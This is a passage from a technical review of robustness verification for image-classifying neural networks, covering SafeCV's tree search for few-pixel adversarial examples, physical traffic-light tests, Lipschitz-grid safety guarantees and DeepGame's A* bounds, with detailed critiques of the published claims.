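2. *Expansion.* The search adds the positions that are one move further on to the tree.
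3. *Simulation.* From each new position, it plays a game to the end by chance. Player I picks keypoints in proportion to their strength, and player II picks pixels from the probability map and a random direction.
4. *Backpropagation.* It adds the reward from the simulated game to the total of every position on the way back to the root, and adds one to each visit count.

In the first step's formula, the average reward gives a higher score to branches that have done well, and the square root gives a higher score to branches with few visits. Suppose the search has visited a position 20 times. It took one branch 15 times, with an average reward of 0.5, and a second branch 5 times, with an average of 0.3. The first scores 0.5 + 0.63 = 1.13 and the second 0.3 + 1.09 = 1.39, so the search tries the second branch next, although its average is lower.

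This balance works less well when adversarial examples are far away. If one branch leads to examples at distance 100 and another to examples at distance 150, their rewards are 0.01 and 0.0067. After 100 visits to the position above, going from 10 to 11 visits lowers a branch's square-root term by about 0.045, more than ten times the difference in reward. Unless the program rescales the rewards, a short search of a large photograph will therefore spread its visits almost evenly across the branches, and the keypoint map will be its main guide.

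After a set time, SafeCV commits to the branch with the highest average reward, which becomes the new root of the search. On player II's turn, it instead takes the worst branch if that player is adversarial, or draws from the map if that player is random. The published pseudocode never returns to branches it has passed over, so an unlucky early choice can rule out the closest adversarial example for the rest of the run.

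### When the search stops

SafeCV is an anytime algorithm, so the user can stop it at any moment and take the closest adversarial example found so far. Wicker and colleagues use time limits and a rule they call *1/ε-convergence*, which ends the search when the best example has not improved for 1/ε rounds (rounded up), or 10 rounds when ε = 0.1.

In theory, the search finds the best possible result once it has explored the whole tree. But going 20 rounds without improvement is weak evidence that the unvisited parts contain nothing better. Even if a change can only make a pixel of an MNIST digit fully black or fully white, there are up to 1,568 ways to change one pixel and about 1.2 million ways to change two. A search that stops early therefore gives only an upper bound on the maximum safe radius. Wicker and colleagues prove safety theorems for networks with a known Lipschitz constant, but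 these apply only to a completed search. Wu and colleagues later kept the keypoints and the tree search in DeepGame and added a separate calculation of lower bounds.

When an upper bound is very small, it can be possible to show that it is exact. A one-pixel adversarial example gives the exact radius in pixels, because no adversarial example can change fewer. For two MNIST digits, SafeCV's best result stopped improving at two changed pixels after fewer than 50 rounds, and Wicker and colleagues report that they confirmed these results were optimal. Ruling out a one-pixel example by brute force is easy for a small network, since trying all 255 other values for each of the 784 pixels takes 199,920 runs.

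The plots also level off on photographs, but that means much less. Wicker and colleagues ran SafeCV on VGG16, a large ImageNet network that DLV had also been applied to. The network classified a great white shark as a tiger shark after 113 pixel changes, a crutch as a bakery after 143, and a pinwheel as a radio telescope after 287. Wicker and colleagues describe the shark and crutch searches as clearly converging over 20 simulations, but that few simulations cover almost none of a tree with 10⁴⁷⁰ positions.

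Closer examples may exist. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) changed an average of only 48 pixels in successful non-targeted attacks on another ImageNet network, Inception v3, which takes larger input images. The networks and photographs differ, so this isn't a direct comparison.

### The comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In their main experiment, Wicker and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and gave SafeCV one minute per image to find any misclassification. They compared the average L0 distance with those of two white-box attacks. JSMA, which also appeared in the DLV experiments, starts with no changed pixels and adds the most influential ones. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, usually called CW, starts with the full set of pixels as candidates for change and repeatedly excludes the one that contributes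 least, until it can no longer find an adversarial example by changing only the remaining pixels.

| Method | Access to the network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCV | output only | 14.1 | 9 |
| CW | full | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| JSMA, using the final confidences | full | 17 | 25 |
| JSMA, using the scores behind them | full | 20 | 20 |

SafeCV thus did better than both versions of JSMA without any access to the weights. On MNIST, CW's average was 40% lower than SafeCV's. The published averages do not show which of the two found closer examples on CIFAR-10, because they are in different units. Wicker and colleagues explain in a footnote that CW's 5.8 is the number of changed pixels, while the other figures are numbers of changed input values, of which a colour pixel has three. In input values, CW's average would be between 5.8 and 17.4, and SafeCV's 9 changed values could be as few as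 three pixels.

Wicker and colleagues also took the CW and JSMA figures from Carlini and Wagner instead of running those attacks themselves. Carlini and Wagner had used their own networks and the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. The CIFAR-10 networks in the two papers have different layers. For MNIST, the main text of the SafeCV paper describes a network with two convolutional layers, but the appendix lists the four-layer network that Carlini and Wagner used.

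The CW figures are also for what Carlini and Wagner call the best case, in which they attack every wrong class in turn and keep the easiest. They note that an image which the network already misclassifies then counts as needing no change. Their CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate. If a fifth of the images contributed zeros, the average for the rest was closer to 7.4 pixels. (This uses 5.9, the average in a version of their paper, instead of the 5.8 that Wicker and colleagues print.)

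Speed is even harder to compare. Wicker and colleagues write that JSMA takes several minutes per image and that CW is ten times slower than JSMA. Carlini and Wagner report that their L0 attack is two to ten times slower than their optimised version of JSMA, but faster than the original. They declined to publish exact times because some of the programs ran in parallel on a graphics card and others did not.

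SafeCV's time settings are also unclear, because the paper gives 20 seconds for the whole search but 60 seconds for each move. The one-minute limit in the results suggests that the two figures are swapped. In a later comparison that ran all the tools on 1,000 test images, Ruan and colleagues found closer adversarial examples on MNIST with L0-TRE than with SafeCV.

The experiment also does not show how much the keypoints help. Wicker and colleagues expect the tree search to learn which parts of an image matter even if it starts from a random map, only more slowly. Comparing SafeCV with CW and JSMA does not test this, because those methods differ from SafeCV in many other ways. Testing it would require running the same search with a uniform map in place of the SIFT map.

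### The traffic-light network

Wicker and colleagues then turned to a more serious task, using the network that had won Nexar's traffic-light contest. Nexar had published more than 18,000 dashboard-camera images, and entrants had to classify each as showing a red light, a green light or no light. The winning network is small, with three convolutional layers, and takes a 112 × 112 colour image (37,632 input values). The SafeCV paper gives the network's accuracy as above 90%, but the training curves in its appendix peak at about 87% on test images. Kwiatkowska's talk gave the accuracy as 95%.

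On 1,000 images, SafeCV needed to alter an average of 4.85 input values, about 0.013% of the total, to change the network's classification. It took 0.303 seconds per image, including reading and writing files. In two of the published examples, changing a single pixel made the network classify a green light as red, with 56% and 76% confidence.

The more dangerous error is to classify a scene as green when it has no green light. To test for it, Wicker and colleagues excluded the images that the network already classified as green and ran a targeted search on the other 500. SafeCV got the network to classify all 500 as green, with an average of 3.23 changed values and 0.21 seconds per image. If each changed pixel counted as three values, most of these images needed only one changed pixel. The 500 may include scenes with no traffic light as well as red lights, because they were selected only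 for not being classified as green. The paper gives no separate figure for red lights.

Forcing one particular answer took fewer changes on average than forcing any wrong answer, but the two averages cover different images. For a given image, the targeted task can never be the easier one. If the non-targeted search did as well as the targeted one on the 500 images that were not green, then it needed about 6.5 changed values on average for the 500 green images. On these figures, the network's answer was harder to change when it was "green" than when it was one of the other two.

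These are upper bounds, but they are so low that the true values can't be much lower. They show that the network is not robust to changes of a few pixels. The implications for a car on the road are less certain, because SafeCV changed the 112 × 112 image that enters the network, not the scene in front of the camera. An attacker who can only alter physical objects needs a change that still causes a misclassification after passing through the camera and any later processing.

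### The printed photograph

At the time, researchers disagreed about whether adversarial examples still work outside the computer. In July 2017, three months before the SafeCV preprint, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that they mostly do not, because a car sees a sign from changing distances and angles. They printed 130 stop signs on A4 paper, each in its original form and three altered versions, and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They used YOLO, an object detector, which has to locate objects in a scene as well as label them. The table shows how often the program recognised the printed and photographed version of an altered sign whose digital image it had misclassified.

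| Attack | Built against a detector: 0.5 m | 1.5 m | Built against a classifier: 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 78% | 82% | 70% | 22% |
| The same in many small steps | 32% | 86% | 60% | 67% |
| L-BFGS, a general optimisation method | 51% | 93% | 90% | 100% |

Most of the attacks lost much of their effect, usually more at the greater distance. The clear exception was an attack that worked better from farther away, which Lu and colleagues attributed to its coarser pattern. They also drove a car towards printed signs with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO classified one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. They had much less evidence about angles, which came from a single simple test, and they said that a proper experiment was still to be done.

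Wicker and colleagues tried to refute this claim. They photographed a few traffic lights in Oxford and used SafeCV to find adversarial examples for YOLO. They printed one of these and photographed the print from several angles and distances. YOLO recognised the traffic lights in the unaltered pictures. In the altered ones it detected ovens, microwaves and television screens, and in one case a pizza. Wicker and colleagues conclude that their examples defeat the claim, and they attribute this to SIFT, which finds the same keypoints whatever the scale or rotation.

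The test shows that at least one adversarial example can survive printing and some changes of viewpoint, which is enough to refute a claim that none can. But Lu and colleagues' claim was about how often existing attacks succeed, and they explicitly left open whether someone could construct examples that work from most viewpoints. The test consists of a few photographs of one print and gives no success rate, so it cannot be compared with measurements on 130 signs.

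The explanation is also doubtful, because the network's mistake doesn't necessarily persist when the picture is rotated or resized just because SIFT's keypoints stay in place. SafeCV sets pixels to the extremes of their range, and such strong contrasts may remain after printing and photographing better than faint patterns do. Printing adversarial examples with equally strong changes at random positions would have helped to separate the two explanations.

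Better evidence soon came from the other side of the dispute. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, still argued that existing physical examples did not fool detectors. By December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, had built some that did. They took five frames from each of 22 videos of a camera approaching a stop sign, and used the frames from 12 videos to find a single pattern that lowered the stop-sign score of the detector, Faster R-CNN, across all those frames. When they inserted such patterns digitally into new videos, the detector no longer recognised the sign reliably. They then printed three patterns and stuck them on a real sign. Two fooled the detector only occasionally, and the third, which was much more extreme, worked better.

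Lu and colleagues found that a tiny change is enough to fool a detector on a single image, but a pattern that works across many views has to alter the sign conspicuously. The maximum safe radius is defined for a single stored image, so a very small radius, like those of the Nexar images, does not imply that an equally small change to a real traffic light would fool a classifier in a moving car. Physical attacks remain a concern, however. Yan and Yin (2025) review a decade of research in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* and still describe adversarial examples as a huge risk for automated driving.

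## From finitely many tested images to a guarantee

DLV and SafeCV both run the network on finitely many images, but a lower bound on the MSR must also hold for the infinitely many untested ones. Wicker and colleagues proposed a way to cover these in 2018, and Wu and colleagues revised it for the DeepGame paper. In both versions, the tested images form a regular grid, and a Lipschitz constant limits how much the network's confidences can change between grid points.

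The revised version leads to a theorem whose condition is so strict that, apart from rare coincidences, it holds only in a neighbourhood with no adversarial examples. The theorem can therefore prove a neighbourhood safe. Although it seems to bracket the MSR to within any error the user chooses, it cannot measure the distance to an adversarial example when the neighbourhood contains one.

### A grid of test images

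The user chooses a step size τ and a neighbourhood of radius R around the image α. The *τ-grid* consists of all images in the neighbourhood whose input values each differ from those of α by a whole multiple of τ. A program can reach any of these images from α by changing one input value by τ at a time.

With two inputs and τ = 0.1, the grid points are the corners of squares with sides of 0.1. The point farthest from all the corners is the centre of a square, which is half a diagonal away, or about 0.071 in L2. In general, rounding an image to the nearest grid image changes each of the n inputs by at most τ/2. The distance between the two is therefore at most

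½d(k,τ) = ½ · n^(1/k) · τ

Here k is 1, 2 or ∞, depending on the distance used, and d(k,τ) is the diagonal of one grid cell. Balls of this radius centred on every grid image leave no gaps.

| Distance | Ball radius | 28 × 28 grey image (n = 784) | 224 × 224 colour image (n = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | ½nτ | 392τ | 75,264τ |
| L2 | ½√n · τ | 14τ | 194τ |
| L∞ | ½τ | ½τ | ½τ |

A larger Lipschitz constant can offset the advantage of the small L∞ radius. Changing all 784 pixels by r moves the image a distance of r in L∞ but 28r in L2, so a network's L∞ Lipschitz constant can be up to 28 times its L2 constant.

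The balls can miss a few images at the edge of the neighbourhood. For example, the neighbourhood of L2 radius 0.1 around (0.2, 0.1) contains five grid points, the centre and its four neighbours. None of the balls around these points contains (0.27, 0.17), whose nearest grid point, (0.3, 0.2), is outside the neighbourhood. The covering proof by Wu and colleagues assumes that all corners of a cell belong to the grid, which is not true here. Also testing grid images up to ½d(k,τ) beyond the edge would fix this, as would claiming safety only up to R − ½d(k,τ).

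The method does not work for L0 because an image between grid points may differ from the nearest one in all 784 pixels, however small τ is. Wu's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, instead attributes the problem to the Lipschitz inequality failing for that distance. The inequality does hold if the inputs stay between 0 and 1. No input can then change by more than 1, so the L1 distance is never larger than the L0 distance, and any L1 constant also works for L0.

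### When one test is enough for a whole ball

Running the network on a grid image classifies only the centre of its ball. To draw a conclusion about the rest, both papers define a *misclassification aggregator*. An image is an aggregator for a given radius if it is misclassified whenever any image within that radius is misclassified. If an aggregator is correctly classified, then so is every image in its ball. A misclassified image is always an aggregator.

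Wu and colleagues use Lipschitz constants to check whether grid images are aggregators. The reasoning is the same as in the first section, where we derived a safe radius from a lead in confidence. If a grid image's top class leads by 0.9 and the lead shrinks by at most 10 per unit of distance, every image within 0.09 of the grid image has the same class.

In general, let g be the margin between a grid image's top class and its closest rival. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the top class's confidence plus the largest constant of any rival. The ball has a single class if its radius is at most g/K, apart from possible ties at its surface. Since the radius is ½d(k,τ), the condition is

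d(k,τ) ≤ 2g / K

and it has to hold at every grid image. The margin comes directly from the network's output, but K has to come from somewhere else.

### Lipschitz constants from the weights

Each layer's constant can be calculated from its weights, and multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid constant for the whole network. For example, if one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 6.

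Fully connected and convolutional layers multiply their inputs by a matrix of weights and usually add fixed numbers, which do not affect distances. For L1, the layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute values in any column of the matrix. For L∞, it is the largest such sum in any row. For L2, it is the largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The linear classifier from the first section has the one-row matrix (3, 4), so these rules give 4, 7 and 5, as found there. The constant is 1 for ReLU and ¼ for the sigmoid function. For the other common layers, both grid papers rely on the DeepGO result by Ruan and colleagues.

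A constant calculated in this way is safe to use in a proof, but it is usually much too large. Suppose a network takes one number x, computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and subtracts the second from the first. The result is always x, so the true constant is 1. But each of the two layers has a matrix with entries 1 and −1, which gives an L2 constant of √2, so the product is 2. Ten of these blocks in a row still return x, but the product is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

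The product is too large because it assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as possible. In the example, only one of the two ReLU units is ever active, so this cannot happen. In larger networks, the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most.

The condition adds the constants of two classes, which can also exaggerate how fast the margin changes. If one class has the score 3x + 4y and its rival has 3x + 3y, their L2 constants are 5 and about 4.24, which add up to about 9.24. But the margin between them is y, which has a constant of 1.

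A third cause is that the product holds for all inputs, whereas a proof about one image only needs a constant for its neighbourhood. Wu defines the best constant for a region as the highest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs in that region. This constant can be much lower than the one for the whole input space, but it is hard to compute. Estimating it from samples, as CLEVER does, is easier but unsound.

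Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a tight Lipschitz constant is difficult to find, so they choose a step size τ and assume that the network has some Lipschitz constant K. This is enough to state a theorem, but anyone applying it to a particular network needs a value for K to tell whether τ is small enough.

If the constant K is small, the grid may not be needed, because one run on α gives a safe radius of g/K. This radius is useful when K is close to 1, and researchers have since trained networks to keep K small. Lipschitz constants also matter in randomised smoothing, where a classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) examines how smoothing and Lipschitz continuity together affect the provably safe radius. Proofs for smoothed classifiers also depend on statistics, because the vote uses a finite sample of noisy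 copies.

### The claimed error bound

The *finite maximum safe radius*, or FMSR, is the distance from α to the nearest adversarial example on the grid. If the grid contains none, Wu and colleagues set the FMSR to a value just above R. Their theorem states that, if the Lipschitz condition holds at every grid image,

FMSR − ½d(k,τ) ≤ MSR ≤ FMSR

The upper bound needs no condition, because every adversarial example on the grid is also one in the full input space. For the lower bound, let x be the adversarial example nearest to α, and let v be the grid image nearest to x. The distance between x and v is at most ½d(k,τ), so x is in v's ball. If v is an aggregator, it must be misclassified too. Its distance from α is at most MSR + ½d(k,τ), so the FMSR is also at most MSR + ½d(k,τ).

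For a targeted radius, v must also belong to the target class. The definition of an aggregator allows v to belong to some other wrong class, but the Lipschitz condition rules this out because it allows only one class in each ball.

Wu and colleagues describe the error as inversely proportional to the Lipschitz constants. A network whose output changes faster has a larger constant, which requires a finer grid. A finer grid has smaller balls, so the error is smaller.

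### How many images the grid contains

For an MNIST digit with n = 784, a cell's L2 diagonal is 28τ. With a margin of 0.9 and constants that add to 10, the condition requires 28τ ≤ 0.18, so τ is at most about 0.0064. That gives each pixel about 156 values between 0 and 1, and the input space about 10¹⁷¹⁹ grid images. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ 28 × 28 images with 8 bits per pixel, so the grid reduces the exponent by less than a tenth.

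These figures assume a margin of at least 0.9 at every grid image. The smallest margin determines the step, so a single image with a margin of 0.09 would reduce the step to 0.00064.

Even a small neighbourhood can require a huge number of tests. Running the network on α alone proves safety up to an L2 distance of 0.09. Extending the proof to 0.1 requires testing images that differ from α by one step in any 241 of the 784 pixels. There are about 10²⁰⁸ ways to choose those pixels, and each choice gives at least one grid image to test.

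Rearranging the test images would not solve the problem. Covering a neighbourhood of radius 0.18 with balls of radius 0.09 takes at least 2⁷⁸⁴ balls, or about 10²³⁶, because the neighbourhood has 2⁷⁸⁴ times the volume of each ball. This assumes a mostly grey image, whose pixels have room to become both lighter and darker. The count is lower for a digit on a black background, since black pixels can only become lighter.

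The published descriptions of the grid's size are inconsistent. Wu and colleagues write that the number of grid points is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz constant, which would make less stable networks easier to verify. In the thesis, Wu changes this to "proportional", which corrects the direction but still greatly understates the rate. Doubling the constant halves τ and so doubles the number of values for each of the n input dimensions, which multiplies the number of grid points by about 2ⁿ. Wu is more accurate when discussing running time in the thesis, saying that the search space grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

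### Why the condition excludes a class change

Even with unlimited computing time, the theorem would not give a bracket around an adversarial example inside the neighbourhood. This follows from the published lemmas, although Wu and colleagues do not say so when they state the theorem.

Two neighbouring grid images are one step apart, so the point halfway between them is τ/2 from each. For L1 and L2 with at least two inputs, the balls have a radius larger than τ/2, so both balls contain this point. Under the Lipschitz condition, each ball has only one class. Because the two balls share a point, they have the same class, and so do the two grid images. A chain of single steps connects every grid image to α, so they all have α's class. The grid therefore contains no adversarial example, and the FMSR is the value just above R.

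If the condition holds everywhere, the neighbourhood is safe, apart from any gaps at its edge. If the nearest adversarial example is well inside the neighbourhood, the condition fails at some grid image near the class boundary. The error bound is then unproven, no matter how small τ is.

For L∞, the balls are cubes that touch only at their faces, so the condition could hold on both sides of a class boundary only if the boundary ran exactly along those faces.

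The journal version in *Theoretical Computer Science* has the same problem, because Wu and colleagues again require the condition at all grid images. Huang also requires it in his lecture slides on the method, *Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. The paper gives a similar error bound for feature robustness, the distance an attacker needs when an opponent picks which part of the image may change. That bound depends on the same condition.

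The linear classifier from the first section has score 3x + 4y − 2 and an L2 radius of 0.2 at (0.2, 0.1). On a grid with τ = 0.1, the nearest point with a positive score is (0.3, 0.3), so the FMSR is about 0.224. Subtracting half the diagonal of a grid cell gives a lower bound of about 0.153, and the true radius lies between these two values.

But the theorem does not justify this bracket, because its condition fails at (0.3, 0.2). The score there is −0.3, and a move of 0.071, the radius of the ball, can change it by up to 0.354, so the ball contains points of both classes.

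The bracket is right here only by luck. If the score is 5x − 2.05 instead, it has to rise by 1.05 at (0.2, 0.1) to change the class, so the true L2 radius is 0.21. The grid point (0.4, 0.1) has a score of −0.05 and keeps the original class, while (0.5, 0.1) has a score of 0.45 and changes it. The FMSR is therefore 0.3, and the formula gives a bracket of 0.229 to 0.3. The true radius is below the lower bound, so anyone who relied on that bound would call a region safe when it contains points of another class.

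For L2, requiring only that every grid image is an aggregator helps only when there are fewer than four inputs, even though misclassified images meet that requirement automatically. With four or more inputs, the ball radius is at least τ, so every grid image is in its neighbours' balls. A correctly classified aggregator cannot have a misclassified image in its ball, so its neighbours are correctly classified too, and the same reasoning extends from α to the whole grid. For an MNIST digit, the ball radius is 14τ, so each ball includes every grid image that differs from its centre by one step in up to 196 pixels.

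The grid can still give valid upper and lower bounds if one computes them separately. Any adversarial example on the grid gives an upper bound. For a lower bound, one looks for a smaller neighbourhood where the condition holds throughout, including just beyond its edge. With the score 3x + 4y − 2 and τ = 0.05, this proves safety up to a distance of 0.129, and the nearest adversarial grid point is at 0.212. Both bounds approach the true radius as τ shrinks, provided the network's top two confidences are never equal inside that radius. But the gap between the bounds depends on the network as well as on τ, so a user cannot fix its size by choosing a step size.

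### The 2018 version

Wicker and colleagues had made a weaker claim, because their general theorem gives only a yes-or-no answer. The neighbourhood is safe if all grid images are aggregators and none in the neighbourhood is adversarial. They suggest reducing τ until the search finds an adversarial example or all the grid images are aggregators. This procedure avoids the problem with the error bound because it doesn't use the theorem to locate a class boundary, but it has two other flaws.

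The first is the radius of the L1 balls, which Wicker and colleagues set to τ/2. This is too small. With two inputs, the centre of a grid square is at an L1 distance of τ from every corner, and the balls cover only half the area. With n inputs they cover 1/n! of the volume, which for ten inputs is less than a millionth. The paper allows other distances as long as the balls cover the neighbourhood, which L∞ balls of radius τ/2 do. The 2020 version corrects the radius to ½d(k,τ).

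The other flaw is in how they choose τ. They define a *minimum confidence gap* ℓ as the smallest change in the confidence of an image's original class, over all pairs of images with different classes. They require τ ≤ 2ℓ/ħ, where ħ is the network's L1 Lipschitz constant.

For a continuous network that uses at least two classes, this gap has no positive minimum. As a picture of a 3 gradually changes into a picture of a 7, the class changes at some point. The images just before and just after that point are almost identical, so the network's confidence in "3" is almost the same for both. Taking images ever closer to that point makes the difference arbitrarily small, so ℓ is effectively zero and no positive τ meets the condition.

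With three or more classes, the gap can be zero even for images that are far apart. A network might give three classes the confidences 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for one image, and 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 for another. The top class changes from the first to the second, but the confidence in the first is 0.40 for both images.

Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test images, or computing it with Ruan and colleagues' reachability analysis. An exact computation over all real-valued images would return zero, but an estimate from a dataset would usually be positive, because datasets rarely contain two almost identical images on opposite sides of a class boundary. A τ based on this estimate would be too large, and the resulting "safe" verdict would be unsound.

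The 2020 condition replaces ℓ with the margin at each grid image, which is positive unless two classes are tied. The new condition can therefore hold in a safe neighbourhood, whereas the 2018 condition cannot hold for any continuous network. Neither flaw affects the adversarial examples that SafeCV found.

### Grids that contain every 8-bit image

These difficulties come from the images between grid points, and a fine enough grid leaves no stored 8-bit images there. Their pixel values are multiples of 1/255 after rescaling, so a grid with τ = 1/255 around a stored image contains every other stored image in the neighbourhood. Testing them all gives the exact MSR for stored images, without balls or a Lipschitz constant.

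As with DLV, the obstacle is the number of images, so an exhaustive test is realistic only when very few pixels change. Testing every one-pixel change takes 199,920 runs, as calculated earlier. Two-pixel changes take about 20 billion, which is possible for a small network on fast hardware, and three-pixel changes take about 1.3 × 10¹⁵. Testing every change of one or two pixels could therefore prove that the L0 radius of a digit is at least three pixels, without any knowledge of the network's weights. For L2 or L∞, a complete test of this kind is possible only for tiny changes.

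The MSR for stored images can be slightly larger than the MSR for real-valued inputs. Suppose the score is 5x − 2.05 and the input is x = 0.2, which is stored as 51. The class changes at x = 0.41, or 104.55 on the stored scale, so the nearest stored value with a different class is 105. The radius is then 54/255, or about 0.212, compared with 0.21 for real values. The larger radius is the correct one for someone who can alter only the stored image.

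Many programs resize or otherwise process an image before the network receives it, which produces values between the 256 levels. The exhaustive argument still works if each test starts with the stored image and runs the whole program, but not if the tester applies the grid to the processed values, because a different stored image may lead to values that are not on that grid. The step also has to be exactly 1/255. A step of 2/255 would skip every odd change to a pixel, and a proof would again need a Lipschitz constant to cover the skipped images.

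## Computing lower and upper bounds on the safe radius: the DeepGame tool

DeepGame runs two searches on the τ-grid. One looks for adversarial examples and lowers the upper bound on the MSR each time it finds a closer one. The other works outwards from the original image and raises the lower bound as it rules out nearby grid images. Wu and colleagues designed both as anytime algorithms, like SafeCV.

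DeepGame still uses SafeCV's Monte Carlo tree search with two cooperating players to compute the upper bound. It computes the lower bound with A*, a standard method for finding shortest paths.

### How A* raises the lower bound

A* keeps a list of images it has reached but not yet explored. For each image v on the list, it computes the sum of the distance from the original image α to v and h(v), an estimate of the distance from v to the nearest adversarial example. It then removes the image with the lowest sum from the list. If that image is adversarial, the search ends. Otherwise, A* adds to the list every image that differs from the removed one by one step of size τ in one input, up to 1,568 images for an MNIST digit, and repeats.

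The function h is called the *heuristic*, and the textbook section *3.6 Informed (Heuristic) Search* defines a heuristic as *admissible* if it never exceeds the cost of the cheapest path to a goal. With an admissible heuristic, the first adversarial example that A* takes off the list is the nearest one on the grid. If a nearer one existed, some image on the path to it would still be on the list with a lower total, and A* would have taken that image first. For the same reason, the lowest total on the list is always a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial grid image.

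DeepGame's heuristic is the margin divided by a sum of Lipschitz constants:

h(v) = g(v) / K

Here g(v) is v's margin and K is the sum of Lipschitz constants from the grid condition. As shown there, no image closer than g(v)/K can have a different class, so with a valid K the heuristic h never overestimates the distance. If K is set too high, h is smaller than it could be, and the search is slower but still correct. If K is set too low, h can overestimate the distance, and A* may miss the nearest adversarial example.

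A small example uses the linear classifier from the first section, with the score 3x + 4y − 2, the starting point (0.2, 0.1), τ = 0.1 and the L1 distance. The score's L1 constant is 4, so h is the absolute value of the score divided by 4. At the start, the score is −1 and the total of the distance and h is 0 + 0.25. A* explores this point, then (0.2, 0.2), with a total of 0.1 + 0.15, and (0.2, 0.3), with a total of 0.2 + 0.05. The next point up, (0.2, 0.4), has a positive score and is at distance 0.3. Before accepting it, A* has to explore (0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.2), which both have a total of 0.275. Neither leads to a closer point with a positive score, so the search returns 0.3.

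### The grid radius and the true radius

The true L1 radius at this point is 0.25. A* correctly found the nearest adversarial example on the grid, but there are nearer ones between the grid points, just beyond (0.2, 0.35). Even before the search ended, the lowest total on the list had reached 0.275, which was a valid lower bound for the grid but larger than the true radius.

A lower bound from A* therefore applies to the FMSR, the radius measured on the grid. The error-bound theorem converts it to a bound on the true radius by subtracting half a cell's diagonal, which is 14τ for an MNIST digit in L2. If the search has ruled out every grid image closer than 14τ, the subtraction leaves a lower bound of zero, which proves nothing about the true radius. Even that search must rule out every image that differs from the original by one step in up to 195 pixels, and there are more than 10¹⁸⁹ such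 images.

The theorem's condition makes the search look even less useful, because it requires g/K to be at least 14τ at every grid image, including the original. If that holds, running the network once on the original image proves a safe radius of 14τ. The grid search improves on this only after it has ruled out every grid image up to 28τ away, the distance to an image with all 784 pixels changed by one step, and no program could search that many images.

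### Why the search order can fail in L2

The usual proof for A* assumes that distances add up along a path. The course notes *exercises 1 solutions*, for example, define the cost of a path as a sum of positive step costs. The assumption holds for L1, where each step away from the original image adds exactly τ. But in L2, changing one pixel by τ and then another by τ gives a distance of √2 τ, not 2τ.

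*Safety Evaluation of Attention Models for Image Classification Problems* (Zhang, 2022), a student project that Kwiatkowska supervised at Oxford, updates DeepGame and gives pseudocode for its A* search. The pseudocode adds h(v), an estimate of the remaining distance, to the straight-line distance between v and the original image. In L2, this sum can be larger than the distance from the original to an adversarial example that A* would reach through v, so the search can go wrong even if h never overestimates the remaining distance.

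Suppose one adversarial example changes five pixels by one step each, at an L2 distance of √5 τ, or about 2.24τ, from the original image. Another changes a sixth pixel by three steps, at a distance of 3τ. Suppose also that h exactly equals the distance to the nearer example. To reach the first example, A* has to pass through an image with two of the five pixels changed. This image is √2 τ from the original and √3 τ from the example, which adds up to a total of about 3.15τ. Every image on the direct path to the second example has a total of at most 3τ. A* therefore reaches the second example first and returns 3τ, although the nearest adversarial example is at 2.24τ.

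Changing the formula for the total fixes this. If the search never undoes a change, any adversarial example reached through v is at an L2 distance of at least √(‖v − α‖² + h(v)²) from the original image. Zhang says the original program avoids undoing changes. In the example, using this bound as the total gives 2.24τ for the image with two changed pixels, so A* finds the nearer adversarial example first. Setting h to zero also works, but A* then explores the grid strictly in order of distance, without using the margins to guide it.

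Wu and colleagues also state that all nodes at the same depth of the search tree are equally far from the original image. This is true in L1 as long as no step undoes another or runs into the limits of 0 and 1. In L2, the distance after k steps ranges from τ√k, if each step changes a different pixel, to kτ, if they all change the same one. A complete search to depth 100 therefore rules out adversarial grid images only up to about 10τ, not 100τ. In L∞, 100 steps that each change a different pixel leave the image only τ away.

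### Feature robustness

DeepGame can also measure *feature robustness*, the distance an attacker needs when an opponent decides which part of the image the attacker may change. The program first divides the pixels into non-overlapping features. The opponent, player I, then picks a feature and the attacker, player II, changes pixels in it, and they repeat this until the class changes. Player I tries to maximize the total distance, while player II tries to minimize it. If player I can prevent a class change within the distance limit d, the feature robustness is by convention a value just above d.

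Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an image divided into four features, using the L0 distance. Changing two pixels is enough to change the class if the attacker can choose them freely. Within a single feature, the attacker needs to change 3, 4, 3 or 5 pixels, depending on the feature, so the two pixels of the closest adversarial example must be in different features. The feature robustness depends on the limit.

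- With a limit below 3 pixels, the attacker cannot succeed in any feature, so the value is just above the limit.
- With a limit of 3 or 4, the attacker can succeed in some features, but the opponent picks the fourth one. The value is again just above the limit.
- With a limit of 5 or more, the attacker can succeed in every feature. The opponent still picks the fourth, and the value is 5.

Feature robustness thus describes the image's most robust feature. Wu suggests a use for it that depends on the least robust one. If the most vulnerable feature is a cat, and a small ink stain on the cat does not change the class, then the same stain on any other feature will not change it either. This argument depends on the smallest of the four numbers, 3, rather than the feature robustness of 5. It also doesn't cover a stain that crosses from one feature into another, because changing two pixels can then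 be enough to change the class.

The value of 5 also assumes that the attacker can change several pixels in one turn, which Wu's definition allows. Zhang describes the game with a single step per turn. This limit makes no difference when the players cooperate, but an opponent can exploit it by switching features partway through. Suppose the class changes when both pixels of feature A or both pixels of feature B have changed. An attacker who can change both in one turn needs only two pixels. If the attacker can change only one per turn, the opponent can pick A first and then B, and the attacker will need a third pixel.

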